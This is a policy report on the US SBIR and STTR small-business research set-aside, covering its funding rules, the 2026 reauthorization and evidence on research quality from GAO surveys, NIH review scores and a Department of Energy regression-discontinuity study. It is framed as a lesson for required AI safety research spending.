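# Research quality under the US SBIR set-aside, and what it suggests for required AI safety research

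## How the small business set-aside works

Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) is a United States programme that pays small firms to do research and development (R&D) for federal agencies. By law, each agency that spends heavily on outside research must set aside a minimum percentage of that spending for SBIR. Congress created the programme in 1982. In 1992 it added a smaller companion, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), in which the firm must partner with a research institution, typically a university or federal laboratory. The Small Business Administration (SBA) coordinates both. In a news release, *Administrator Loeffler Applauds SBIR-STTR Reauthorization* (2026), the SBA put their combined spending since 1982 at more than $81 billion, across over 34,000 firms.

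The rule has been in force for more than forty years, apart from a six-month gap in 2025–26, and auditors, economists and the National Academies have all studied what the reserved money achieved. Their findings are relevant to AI regulation because some proposals would make developers spend a fixed share of their research budgets on safety. SBIR is a long-running example of a law that sets the share but lets whoever must spend the money choose the projects.

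### The 1982 Act and its goals

The *Small Business Innovation Development Act of 1982* required every federal agency that spent more than $100 million a year on outside research to spend a small percentage of that money with small firms. *Small Business Research Programs* (Gallo 2022), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) overview, explains the reasoning. Congress held that small firms were among the most cost-effective performers of R&D and were particularly good at turning results into products. Yet large companies, universities and federal laboratories did the vast majority of federally funded research.

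The Act gave the programme four goals: to stimulate innovation, use small businesses to meet federal R&D needs, encourage minority and disadvantaged people to take part in technological innovation, and increase the private sector's commercialization of innovations from federal R&D. None of the four mentions research quality itself.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-265* describes the programmes as giving small businesses a chance to compete for existing federal R&D funding. The set-aside added no new money, so agencies cannot spend what they reserve for SBIR on other outside researchers. Kate Hudson of the Association of American Universities told Zhang (2026), in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization*, that higher education has historically opposed larger set-asides.

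### Who must take part, and how much they must reserve

The percentage applies to an agency's extramural R&D budget, the research money it spends on outside performers. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* of the U.S. Code defines this as the agency's total R&D obligations (the money it has legally committed) minus whatever its own employees spend in government-owned, government-operated facilities. The Department of Energy may leave out its nuclear weapons and naval reactor work, and the intelligence agencies are exempt altogether. *Small Business Research Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that a single appropriations account may mix inside and outside research, or research and other activities, so each agency has to calculate its own base. The method has caused disputes.

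Agencies with extramural R&D budgets above $100 million must run an SBIR programme, and those with budgets above $1 billion must also run an STTR programme. Eleven agencies currently run SBIR programmes, and six of them also run STTR programmes (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse*). The six are the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, plus NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF).

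The required SBIR share has risen in steps since the first year. The table shows the schedule alongside the award totals that Gallo compiled. Years are federal fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

| Fiscal years | Minimum SBIR share | SBIR awards in the last year of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1992 | 0.2%, 0.6%, 1%, then 1.25% | $499 million |
| 1993–1994 | 1.5% | $694 million |
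| 1995–1996 | 2.0% | $875 million |
| 1997–2011 | 2.5% | $2.22 billion |
| 2012–2016 | 2.6%, rising by 0.1 points a year to 3.0% | $2.28 billion |
| 2017 onward | 3.2% | $3.19 billion (2019) |

The STTR minimum is smaller and has also risen over time. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §638*, an online summary of the statute, lists it as 0.15% through 2003 and 0.3% from 2004, with further increases to 0.45% in 2016, where it has stayed.

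Raising the required percentage does not guarantee a proportionally bigger programme. Between 2011 and 2016, the required SBIR share rose by a fifth, but award dollars rose by less than 3%. Total award spending also depends on how much Congress appropriates for research and whether agencies meet the minimum.

The percentage is a minimum, so an agency may spend more. Under the U.S. Code, only awards made through SBIR count towards it, not ordinary research contracts that small firms win in open competition. An agency that already bought a great deal of research from small firms in 1982 therefore still had to set up an SBIR programme and spend the required percentage through it.

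In 2019, for example, the Department of Defense spent $1.572 billion on SBIR, which Gallo reports as 3.04% of its extramural R&D. That implies a base of about $51.7 billion. The required 3.2% of this base was roughly $1.65 billion, so the department fell some $80 million short. The STTR minimum, 0.45% of the same base, was about $233 million, and the department spent $208 million.

### The three phases

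An SBIR project starts with Phase I, which pays for a study of whether an idea is technically feasible. The work normally takes up to six months. Gallo gives the basic award ceiling as $150,000, adjusted for inflation, and agencies may exceed it by half. As of November 2021, this allowed awards of up to $275,766 without a waiver from the SBA. In 2019, 19% of Phase I proposals won funding.

Phase II pays the firm to develop the idea further, often as far as a prototype. The basic ceiling is $1 million, but inflation adjustments and the same 50% allowance had raised it to $1,838,436 by November 2021. The work usually lasts up to two years, and the agency may then make a second Phase II award to continue it. Usually only Phase I winners can apply, which helps explain why 59% of Phase II proposals succeeded in 2019. Some agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Institutes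 of Health (NIH), may also let firms skip Phase I.

Phase III is the stage where the work is put to use or sold, and SBIR does not pay for it. The firm has to find private capital, customers, or an agency willing to spend its ordinary budget. By law, an agency can give a Phase III contract to the firm that did the earlier work without holding a new competition, which is a considerable advantage for the firm.

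Most awards are for Phase I, but most of the money goes to Phase II. In 2019 agencies made 4,002 Phase I awards worth about $700 million and 2,135 Phase II awards worth about $2.5 billion. Counting every award equally in a study therefore gives most of the weight to feasibility studies, whereas weighting awards by dollars gives most of it to prototypes.

To compete, a firm must be a for-profit US business with no more than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates. US citizens or permanent residents must generally own more than half of it, though agencies may award a limited part of the money to firms controlled by venture capital or other investment funds. The project's lead researcher must work primarily for the firm. STTR doesn't require this, so a professor can lead the project without leaving the university. Under STTR, the firm must do at least 40% of the work and the research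 institution at least 30%.

The SBA issues a policy directive and monitors the results, but it does not choose projects. By statute each agency must "unilaterally determine" the categories of projects in its programme. Agency staff write the topics, arrange the reviews and select the winners. NIH and NSF rely largely on outside experts to review proposals, much as they do for academic grants, while Defense and NASA rely on their own scientists and engineers. In a conventional topic the agency specifies the problem it wants solved, while in an open topic the firm proposes both the problem and the solution. Since 2022 Congress has required each part of the Defense Department that runs an SBIR solicitation to include an open topic.

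The U.S. Code tells agencies to consider the commercial potential of Phase II proposals as well as their technical merit and feasibility. It lists the evidence agencies should look for: the firm's record of commercializing earlier research, outside funding commitments for the second phase, and commitments to pay for the third. Outside backing can therefore affect whether a proposal is funded.

### Agencies that buy and agencies that do not

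All eleven agencies work under the same statute but have different goals. Defense and NASA may buy the products they fund. A successful project might produce a spacecraft component or missile part that only the funding agency would buy. Erin Neal, who represents Defense and NASA awardees at a government-relations firm, told Zhang that hypersonic missiles, for example, can't be sold to ordinary consumers.

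NSF and NIH seldom buy the products they fund. They hope that hospitals, laboratories, manufacturers or consumers will want them later. An NSF project that attracts neither an investor nor a customer has usually failed by the agency's own standards, but a Navy project with no private investor may still have done what the Navy asked. The agencies also split their SBIR funds differently between phases. In 2019, NSF spent 38% on Phase I, while Defense spent 85% on Phase II.

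These differences limit how far findings from one agency apply to the whole programme. Defense accounted for 48% of SBIR funding in 2019, and Health and Human Services, the parent department of NIH, for 31%. The Department of Energy, where some of the most careful research on SBIR has been done, accounted for about 8%.

The programme has since grown. The Congressional Research Service reports that agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR and $662 million to STTR in 2022, the latest year for which the SBA has published an annual report. *INNOVATE SBIR*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a lower combined total of $4.12 billion. Its breakdown covers new awards (2,927 in Phase I and 2,344 in Phase II), so the gap may come from further payments on older awards.

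### The lapse of 2025 and the law of 2026

Congress has never made SBIR permanent, and the programme's legal authority expired on 30 September 2025. Firms with existing awards kept working, but the Congressional Research Service reported in December 2025 that agencies had stopped inviting proposals and had suspended the selection and funding of new projects.

The cause was a disagreement in the Senate. Joni Ernst, the Republican who chaired the small business committee, would not renew the programme without changes. Zhang reports that her bill would have capped any one company's lifetime SBIR awards at $75 million and tightened the screening of firms for foreign ties. Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted a one-year extension with no changes while the two sides negotiated. By March 2026, Neal said, the small firms she worked with were "running on fumes". She has an interest in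 saying so, but her remark suggests that private investors were not waiting to step in, which is the usual argument for the programme, and also that some firms had come to depend on it.

President Trump signed the compromise, the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), on 13 April 2026 as Public Law 119-83. It extended both programmes to 30 September 2031 and kept the percentages at 3.2% and 0.45%. Both senators' original bills would have raised the SBIR share. Agencies may carry unspent 2026 money into 2027, which should reduce the effect of the gap. The law also adds security checks and, from fiscal 2027, requires agencies to limit how many proposals a firm can submit.

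The largest change to the awards is a new "strategic breakthrough" award of up to $30 million over at most four years. A firm needs at least one earlier Phase II award and must match the new award dollar for dollar with money from private investors or from government sources outside SBIR and STTR. Only agencies that must spend more than $100 million a year on SBIR can make these awards. The Act limits them to 0.5% of an agency's extramural budget, which is nearly a sixth of the money reserved for SBIR. The Congressional Research Service gives the limit as 0.5% of SBIR funds, which looks like a slip. An agency that used the full allowance would move a good part of its programme from many small awards to a few large ones.

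### What would count as success

Suppose a firm wins $1 million to develop a new sensor, and the sensor works. The award's effect depends on what would have happened without it. If nobody else would have funded the work, the award produced research that would not otherwise exist, which economists call additionality. If an investor would have funded the same work, the award only replaced private money with public money, which economists call crowding out. Because the sensor works in both cases, researchers cannot tell them apart from a list of successful products. They have to compare winners with similar firms that did not receive awards.

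If an agency ranks its proposals from best to worst and funds them in order until the reserved money runs out, raising the required percentage funds proposals just below the old cutoff. The strength of the top projects is therefore a poor guide to what the increase will buy. On the Defense Department's 2019 base, the difference between a 2.5% share and a 3.2% share is about $360 million a year. Because the set-aside draws on existing budgets, that money would otherwise have paid for other research, perhaps at a university or a large contractor. A full assessment would compare the weakest SBIR projects with the research they displaced.

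"Good research" is also hard to define here. Academic science is usually judged by papers and citations, but SBIR projects tend to produce few of either. The statute defines research broadly, from the pursuit of knowledge to the design of prototypes, and a firm that hopes to sell a product has good reason not to publish how it works. Patents can partly replace papers as evidence, but they don't show whether an invention is useful. Venture capital shows that investors believe in a firm, but it is almost no help in judging a part with one military buyer. Sales show that somebody wanted the product, though they also depend on marketing, timing and luck. Expert reviewers can judge technical merit directly, but their ratings don't show whether the work would have happened without SBIR funding.

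No single measure can show how well the programme works, because its goals compete. Gallo quotes a 2020 National Academies report which found that they "appear to be in conflict". The report argued that people who are skilled at research are often less able to turn it into products, and that an emphasis on commercialization may favour projects with quick returns over those with more long-term promise. A programme manager who picks safe, nearly finished products can raise sales figures while making the research less novel.

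Congress has judged SBIR by more than one standard. In the *Small Business Research and Development Enhancement Act of 1992*, which renewed SBIR, it found that the programme had been "a successful method of involving small business concerns" in federal R&D, which is a finding about participation. In 1982 it had requested something closer to an assessment of the work, directing GAO, the audit office now called the Government Accountability Office, to report by 1987 on the nature of the research. GAO's first review examined whether the agencies had set up and funded their programmes as the law required, and left the research itself for later reports.

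## What reviewers and project officers said about research quality

When Congress raises the required share, an agency has to fund proposals further down its ranked list. Suppose the list has 1,000 proposals and the agency has money for the best 100. If Congress doubles the required share and nothing else changes, the agency also funds numbers 101 to 200. The first 100 projects are as good as before, but the average quality falls. The marginal project, which is the weakest one funded, is now number 200.

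In practice, a bigger programme may attract more applicants, and if the number of good proposals doubles along with the money, the quality cutoff stays the same. The agency can also make each award larger instead of funding more projects. And if the 200th-ranked proposal is nearly as good as the 100th, funding further down the list lowers quality only slightly. All of this assumes that a ranking helps predict which projects will succeed, an assumption economists have since tested at the Department of Energy.

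In 1986, Congress told its auditors to compare SBIR research with the agencies' other work. In 1992, as it doubled the required share, it asked them whether quality had dropped.

### The 1989 survey of project officers

GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) drew on project officers, the agency staff who oversee individual research awards. The auditors had first looked for an objective measure of quality, but SBIR projects publish too little for citation counts, the usual measure, to be useful. Almost 80% of the project officers spent no more than a tenth of their time on SBIR. Most of them also managed ordinary research, so they could compare the two.

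GAO wrote to 530 officers at Defense, NASA, Energy, NSF and Health and Human Services (HHS, which includes NIH), which together managed 96% of SBIR money. It asked about 739 projects that started in fiscal 1983 and 1984 and later won Phase II awards. The officers returned forms on 691 of them (93.5%). They compared each project with their other research on nine factors and on overall quality.

| Factor | SBIR project better | About the same | SBIR project worse |
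|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 29% | 50% | 19% |
| Likely to lead to new commercial products | 53% | 29% | 12% |
| Likely to lead to new discoveries | 27% | 47% | 22% |
| Quality of outputs (patents, papers and so on) | 27% | 44% | 20% |
| Skills and expertise | 29% | 57% | 12% |
| Appropriateness of methods | 21% | 67% | 10% |
| Facilities and resources | 14% | 55% | 27% |
| Management of the project | 23% | 55% | 18% |
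| Creativity | 35% | 50% | 12% |
| Dedication of the team | 37% | 48% | 11% |

The remaining officers could not judge or did not answer. The officers rated SBIR teams well on dedication and creativity and badly on equipment, roughly as one would expect of small companies. The teams' main advantage was commercial promise. The officers saw little difference in the likelihood of new discoveries.

On the same form, officers judged that 40% of the SBIR projects carried more technical risk than their other research and that 21% carried less. They said that about 65% had definitely or probably met the agency's expectations, but they credited only 23% with a great or very great contribution to the agency's research goals. They credited 35% with only "some" contribution or little to none.

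Project officers also judged whether the agency would have funded each proposal from ordinary money if SBIR had not existed. They answered definitely or probably yes for 17% of the projects, and definitely or probably no for 52%. Since they rated 79% of the projects as equal to or better than their other research, at least three projects in ten were, in the officers' opinion, as good as ordinary research and still unlikely to get ordinary money. The set-aside evidently changed which projects agencies funded, without always lowering their quality.

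### Why NASA and NSF disagreed

Results differed between agencies, which the overall averages don't show. GAO scored the answers from +2 for "much better" through 0 for "about the same" to −2 for "much worse", then averaged them. The table gives some of the results. The last row is the percentage of officers who spent all or almost all of their other research time on basic research.

| | NASA | Defense | Energy | HHS | NSF |
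|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.03 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| New commercial products | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| New discoveries | 0.28 | 0.23 | −0.03 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| Skills and expertise | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Creativity | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Facilities and resources | 0.01 | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.42 |
| Officers working mainly on basic research | 24% | 17% | 34% | 47% | 85% |

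These differences are small. NASA's score for overall quality is a third of the way from "about the same" to "somewhat better", and NSF's is a quarter of the way towards "somewhat worse". But ranking the agencies by score gives nearly the same order as ranking them by the bottom row. NSF officers were usually comparing small firms with university scientists, while Defense officers were more often comparing them with applied work.

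Across all five agencies, officers who worked almost entirely on basic research rated 20% of their SBIR projects better overall than their other research, compared with 35% for the remaining officers. The gap was wider for creativity (22% against 42%), but the figures for the chance of a commercial product were nearly the same (59% and 57%). So a project's rating probably depended a good deal on the research it was compared with. It isn't possible to tell from the survey how much, because most NSF officers worked on basic research and NSF's small firms may also have been weaker than NASA's.

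The comparison still matters for judging the set-aside, because an officer's other projects are a rough guide to the research that SBIR displaced. NSF officers thought that kind of research was somewhat better than the SBIR projects that replaced it, while NASA and Defense officers thought it was somewhat worse.

The Department of Energy ran its own check with 17 independent technical panels of four to eight members, none of whom had projects in the comparison. They reviewed 90 of the 96 Phase II projects from the department's first two rounds of awards, along with 29 ordinary projects of similar cost, length and subject. In March 1988 the department wrote to GAO that the two groups were of similar quality. But when it finished its report in August, the panels' average ratings showed what the auditors called "a real, although small, difference" in favour of the ordinary projects. The department's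 own project officers had rated the SBIR projects very slightly higher.

In its letter, the department also mentioned the benefits forgone in the programmes that gave up money for SBIR, and called them "difficult to evaluate". Neither the officers nor the panels had tried to measure them.

### How far to trust the ratings

Officers were judging their own portfolios, and many had an interest in reporting that the projects they supervised were good. Those portfolios included both SBIR projects and ordinary research, so it isn't clear which side this favoured. An officer who resented the set-aside could have marked the SBIR projects down. If anything, though, resentment was fading, since 53% of officers said they had become more positive about SBIR since they started working with it, and 12% said they had become more negative.

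The choice of projects is a more serious problem. GAO asked only about Phase II projects, which had already won two competitions. In 1987 about 15% of proposals won a Phase I award and only about 5% reached Phase II. The sample left out Phase I feasibility studies that went no further, but the officers' ordinary research presumably included some failures. This would tend to bias the comparison in SBIR's favor. Also, on 37% of the forms, the officer had no similar research to use and compared the SBIR project with research of a different size or length.

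The projects also began when the required share was at most 0.6%, so they came from near the top of the agencies' lists. Their ratings are weak evidence about the quality of the lowest-ranked projects funded at today's 3.2%.

The survey does contain some evidence on growth and quality, however. Between 1983 and 1987, Phase I awards more than tripled, from 686 to about 2,190, while proposals rose by only two-thirds, from 8,814 to about 14,700. The share of proposals that won awards therefore rose from 8% to 15%. When GAO asked officers how the quality of funded Phase II projects had changed since they began overseeing them, 29% said it had improved, 35% said it was about the same, and fewer than 2% said it had declined. The rest had overseen no other projects or did not answer. Looser competition would be expected to lower quality, but perhaps firms and agencies were learning how to use a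 new programme, and that outweighed the effect.

Officers' use of their ordinary budgets reflects less well on SBIR proposals. Only 12% had ever used regular research money to support an SBIR proposal because SBIR funds had run out, and 79% had not. Administrative obstacles may explain part of this, but more officers would probably have done so if they had often seen unfunded SBIR proposals that were better than their other options.

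In later testimony to Congress, GAO summed up the survey by saying that SBIR research "compares favorably with other federal research". That is fair for the five agencies taken together, but it doesn't describe the answers from NSF or HHS.

### The first step of the 1992 increase

The 1992 law raised the required share from 1.25% to 2.5% in stages. When GAO's auditors started work in 1994, only the first stage had taken effect, a rise to 1.5% in fiscal 1993, so they decided it was too early for another survey. *Federal Research* (1995) relies instead on the proportion of proposals that won awards, the number that agencies considered worthy but could not fund, and interviews with the officials in charge.

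| Agency | Phase I proposals, 1992 | Phase I proposals, 1993 | Awards, 1992 | Awards, 1993 | Award rate, 1992 | Award rate, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 9,911 | 10,802 | 1,176 | 1,226 | 12% | 11% |
| NIH | 1,842 | 2,132 | 541 | 588 | 29% | 28% |
| NASA | 2,535 | 2,880 | 301 | 346 | 12% | 12% |
| NSF | 1,740 | 2,201 | 231 | 284 | 13% | 13% |
| Energy | 1,534 | 1,999 | 198 | 168 | 13% | 8% |
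| All five | 17,562 | 20,014 | 2,447 | 2,612 | 14% | 13% |

The number of proposals rose at every agency. Award rates barely changed, except at Energy, where they fell. GAO concluded that quality had so far kept pace with the programme's growth, but warned that the larger increases were still to come.

The figures support a narrower conclusion, because the first increase was a mild test. SBIR funding rose 37% in the same year, from $508 million to $698 million, but these five agencies made only 7% more Phase I awards, so they had not yet needed to go much further down their lists of proposals. Most of the extra money must have gone into Phase II or into larger awards. Energy, for example, made 30 fewer Phase I awards but made them larger.

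The Air Force's SBIR budget almost doubled in a single year, from $70 million in 1992 to $134 million in 1993. Proposals rose 42%, from 2,119 to 3,010. Evaluators considered 1,174 of them worthy of an award, and the Air Force funded 470, or 16% of all proposals. Its SBIR manager told GAO that the service had absorbed the money without making the programme less competitive. The some 700 worthy proposals left unfunded give that claim some support. But proposals grew less than half as fast as the budget, so the Air Force received about 22 for every million dollars in 1993, down from about 30 in 1992.

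Other agencies also left worthy proposals unfunded. The Army funded 162 of the 750 it considered worthy, and NSF funded 284 of 642. NSF's managers said they could not afford to fund even all the proposals that reviewers had "highly recommended". If these judgements were sound, both agencies could have funded many more projects without lowering their standards.

### The year the National Cancer Institute ran short

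NIH was the exception, with a Phase I award rate more than twice that of any other large agency. In 1989, its SBIR manager warned that NIH did not have enough clearly meritorious applications to absorb an increase in the required share. GAO was then preparing *Small Business* (1989), a review of a proposal to raise that share to 3%.

In fiscal 1993 the shortage appeared at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), the largest of NIH's institutes. The National Academies' *The Landscape of NIH SBIR/STTR Awardees* explains that each institute has its own SBIR allocation because Congress gives each its own budget. A surplus of good proposals at one institute therefore does not automatically help another.

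Outside scientists reviewed the proposals. They first removed those that deserved no further consideration, then scored the rest from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). NIH described scores up to 150 as outstanding, up to 200 as excellent, up to 250 as very good, up to 350 as good, and anything beyond that as acceptable. It considered every scored proposal worthy of funding.

In 1993, NCI had 182 such projects, of which it funded 153 and did not fund 29. GAO broke down the weaker scores, and the top row of the table was calculated by subtracting those projects from the totals.

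| Score (lower is better) | Projects | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| 300 or better | 107 | 106 |
| 301–350 | 42 | 40 |
| 351–400 | 18 | 7 |
| 401–500 | 15 | 0 |

Nearly a third of the projects NCI funded, 47 out of 153, scored worse than 300. The weakest Phase I winner scored 399 at NCI and 186 at the National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, which worked under the same law in the same year. For Phase II, the weakest scores were 289 and 167, respectively.

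This is the clearest case on record of a spending requirement leading an institute to fund almost every proposal that reviewers had not rejected. NCI had to spend the money and had few good proposals left. Senior officials there were worried enough to have staff re-examine the selected projects. The staff concluded that every project had deserved its award, but they were reviewing their own institute's decisions, and a standard that includes "acceptable" is easy to meet.

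NCI received 568 proposals in fiscal 1994. Reviewers rejected 308, and the institute funded 112 and turned down 147 others it considered worthy. Its award rate fell to about 20%, from almost 50% the year before. The weakest Phase I winner scored 298, an improvement of 101 points.

Timing probably explains much of the shortage. Firms competing for fiscal 1993 money had applied during calendar 1992, and Congress did not enact the increase until that October, too late for most applicants to respond. Firms responded in the next round, when proposals across NIH rose by nearly 40%.

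The recovery also came from NCI making fewer awards, 112 compared with 153 before. NIH had raised its Phase I limit from $50,000 to $75,000 for that round, so the same budget would have covered fewer projects. The required share was 1.5% in both years. A sudden increase in funding can exceed the supply of good proposals for a while, and an agency can then restore its standard by attracting more applicants or by paying more for each project.

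### Why the award rate is a weak proxy

NCI's scores are useful because they measure the marginal project directly. For the other agencies, GAO had mainly award rates, which it called one of the best indicators of continuing quality. But an award rate measures how many firms apply for each award, so it can stay level even if the funded projects get worse.

If the award money doubles at the agency in the earlier example, and 1,000 poor proposals join the original 1,000, the agency still funds 10% of what it receives. But the additional awards go to numbers 101 to 200 on the old list, as they would have if nobody new had applied. Counting proposals also overstates competition when firms send the same idea to several agencies, as some did.

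The number of "worthy" proposals does not solve the problem, because each organization set its own standard. The Air Force rated 39% of its 1993 proposals worthy, the Army 26%, and the Advanced Research Projects Agency, another part of the Defense Department, 46%. Nobody checked whether these differences came from the proposals or from the people grading them. Moreover, Congress had asked about the quality of the research itself, and a good proposal may lead to a poor project.

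NIH's award rate later roughly halved for reasons unrelated to the required share. The National Academies' *SBIR/STTR at the National Institutes of Health* (2015) reports that 27.1% of Phase I applications succeeded in fiscal 2008 and only 13.7% in fiscal 2010. The required share stayed at 2.5% and funding was fairly flat, but applications had rebounded after the financial crisis. The lower award rate therefore doesn't show that SBIR research improved.

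The larger increases came in 1995 and 1997, and the auditors did not repeat even this limited test in their final report. GAO's *Federal Research* (1998) covers ten subjects, from budget calculations to the geography of awards, but not research quality. It does include one sign of strong competition at the Department of Defense, whose SBIR manager said that only three of 30,000 proposals had been the sole entry for their topic, and that none of the three had won an award.

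The record may be thin partly because of what the law requires agencies to report. *Reworking the Federal Role in Small Business Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the 1982 Act for requiring agencies to show that they had spent the set-aside but not to show anything about innovation.

### NIH after the later increases

Scientists who depended on NIH grants continued to object as the required share was about to rise from 2% to 2.5%. According to Finn's *NIH 'Reinventing' An Expanding SBIR Program*, they said that NIH's SBIR projects were of lower quality than the basic research it funded, and that money for basic research was already scarce. They had a stake in the outcome, but NCI's 1993 scores gave them some grounds for concern.

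Their proposed remedy, Finn reports, was to require NIH's funded SBIR projects to score at least as well as its funded R01 grants, the standard award for research that scientists propose themselves. SBIR's supporters defeated it. The existing law fixed the amount to be spent and let the quality of the last project funded vary. The proposed rule would have set a minimum score, so in a year like 1993, NCI would have had to find better proposals or leave some of the reserved money unspent.

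The required share rose again after 2011, from 2.5% to 3.2% by 2017. At first the conditions at NIH looked unfavourable, because spending rose while applications fell, the combination most likely to push the cutoff down. NIH's SBIR and STTR spending passed $800 million in fiscal 2014, more than $100 million above the year before, according to the National Academies. Phase I applications had dropped to about 4,500, from well over 5,500 in 2010 and 2011.

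Competition soon tightened. Gowder, in *Useful Stats*, calculated that NIH funded nearly 16% of SBIR and STTR Phase I applications from 2012 to 2021, but only 13% in 2021, when 647 of 5,132 succeeded. Between 2020 and 2021, applications to go straight to Phase II rose from 588 to 851, and Gowder found that their success rate fell from 19% to 15%.

Larger awards may again have absorbed part of the increase. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the SBIR Program at the National Institutes of Health* (2009) reported this pattern in an earlier period, when SBIR funding at NIH rose substantially but the number of new Phase I awards did not.

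By 2024 SBIR applicants were no more likely to win funding than other scientists. NIH (2026) reports that 18.5% of applications for its research project grants succeeded in fiscal 2024, and 13.0% in 2025. SBIRLand's *NIH Agency-Specific Success Rates* (2025) puts the 2024 rate for SBIR Phase I below 18.5% at most institutes. For NCI it gives 4.3%, compared with almost 50% in 1993. SBIRLand is not an official source, so its exact figures need some caution, and all the doubts about award rates apply here too.

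Review scores are better evidence, and NCI publishes its cutoffs. NIH now scores applications from 10 to 90, with lower numbers still better. According to NCI's *Number of RPG Awards*, the 2024 cutoff for SBIR was 25, the same as for the institute's small research grants and its grants to less research-intensive colleges. In 2025 NCI loosened the SBIR cutoff to 27 and kept the other two at 25. By reviewers' scores, then, the marginal SBIR project at NCI has recently been as good as the marginal small grant or slightly worse. R01s are harder to compare because NCI selects them by percentile rank rather than raw score.

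## Winners compared with near-losers at the Department of Energy

Agencies publish the names of SBIR winners but normally keep the losers and their rankings secret, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Sabrina Howell, an economist at New York University, could use the Department of Energy's confidential lists only because she was also an unpaid employee of the department.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used the lists to follow firms that applied to two of the department's offices, Fossil Energy and Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, between 1995 and 2013. Over those years 4,545 firms applied for Phase I awards, and 5,021 of their applications had rankings Howell could use. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014) reported an earlier version of the results. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019),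 a report written for the department, added data on jobs and pay.

### How the comparison works

Suppose 11 firms, about the average number, enter a competition for solar-powered desalination. Outside scientists review the proposals, and officials in the solar office rank them from 1 to 11. A separate SBIR office then decides how many awards the budget allows. If there are two awards, the second-ranked firm wins $150,000 and the third gets nothing, although the officials may have thought them almost equally good. A single pair could differ by chance, but if the last winner does much better than the first loser on average over hundreds of competitions, the award is probably the reason. This method is called regression discontinuity.

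The number of awards varies between competitions, with an average of 1.7, so Howell renumbered the firms around each cutoff. The lowest-ranked winner became +1 and the highest-ranked loser −1. In simplified form, she then estimated:

outcome = τ × award + f(rank) + β₁ × earlier outcome + β₂ × other controls + competition effect + error

Here "award" is 1 for a winner and 0 for a loser, and τ is the effect of winning. The term f(rank) accounts for any tendency of higher-ranked firms to do better, which matters once the comparison includes firms further from the cutoff. The competition effect limits the comparison to firms competing on the same topic in the same year.

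The method depends on four assumptions. Winning must not influence a firm's rank, so Howell excluded from her main sample any firm that had already won an award from these two offices. The officials must not set the cutoff to favour a particular firm, and they did not know how many awards there would be when they ranked the firms. Applicants must not be able to manipulate their rank to land just above the cutoff. And f(rank) must have roughly the right shape, or a steady trend could look like a jump at the cutoff.

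Winners and losers next to the cutoff looked alike beforehand, as they should have if chance decided which of two near-equal firms won. About 9.1% of the winners had already raised venture capital, compared with 8.4% of the losers. The winners averaged 9.4 years old and 15.2 earlier SBIR awards from other agencies, while the losers averaged 10.4 years and 14.2 awards. Howell tested ten such characteristics and found no statistically significant difference in any of them on a standard two-sided test.

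The short lists weaken the comparison, because the second and third firms out of 11 may differ more than the 200th and 201st out of 1,000. Officials also knew things about the applicants that the data don't record. Howell found broadly similar effects in competitions with one, two and three awards, which makes it less likely that a quality gap at one rank produced the result.

### What a Phase I award did for the firm

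In the 2014 draft, Howell found that a Phase I award raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The gain was already 5.8 percentage points within one year and 7.5 within two. Economists using data from the 1980s had disagreed about whether SBIR crowded out private funding. Because winners in Howell's study were more likely to raise venture capital than near-losers, the awards seem to have attracted private money rather than replaced it for first-time winners near the cutoff.

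Winners could have drawn some of that capital away from losers, if an investor who would have backed the third firm backed the second instead. Venture capitalists tend to invest close to home, so such diversion should widen the gap between winners and losers more when they are in the same metropolitan area. The estimated effect was 11.9 points for firms in the same area and 9.9 points for firms in different ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Howell could not test whether winners drew capital away from firms that had never applied.

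The effect on patents is harder to summarize because a few firms account for so many of them. Firms' patents after applying received an average of 12 citations per firm, but the median was zero. In the 2019 report, Howell weighted each patent by the citations it later received. In one statistical model, winners had about 2.5 times as many citation-weighted patents as losers. In another, which uses logarithms and so gives less weight to the few firms with very high counts, winners had about 30% more. The report's summary describes the larger result as a 250% increase, but 2.5 times as many is a 150% increase. The National Academies' account of the study uses the cautious figure of "at least 30 percent".

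Winning also raised the chance that a firm patented at all by 9 percentage points. But in the 2014 draft, Howell measured citations differently and found more patents and no effect on citations. The evidence that awards led to more patents is therefore stronger than the evidence that they led to better ones. Howell also could not tell which patents, if any, came from the project the award had paid for.

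Contractors searched the internet for each firm to determine whether it had survived and made sales. About 63% of winners near the cutoff had sold a product or service at some point, compared with 52% of losers. The searches did not show when sales began, so some firms may have been selling before they applied, but this should have been equally common on both sides of the cutoff.

The evidence on survival conflicts. The 2014 draft reported no robust effect. In the appendix to the 2017 article, Howell estimated that winners were 11 to 18 percentage points more likely to be in business, depending on the model. In 2019, she found no effect on failure using Census Bureau records, which cover every private non-farm business with employees. These records are probably a better guide than internet searches, in which a winning firm may be easier to find, but only about 70% of the applicants could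 be matched to them.

### Jobs and pay

Howell did the Census work with J. David Brown, an economist at the bureau. They had enough data on about 2,100 firms. According to the 2019 report, a Phase I award left a firm with 19% more employees, relative to the year before it applied, than it would otherwise have had. Payroll was 29% higher, revenue 15% higher and the average wage 11% higher.

These effects are large for a small award. The average firm in the sample had 35 employees and an annual payroll of about $2.5 million, so a 29% increase is roughly $700,000 a year. A single $150,000 award could not cover that for long, so the rest must have come from investors, customers or further government awards. Winning Phase I also lets a firm apply for Phase II, so the estimates include any effect of that later public money.

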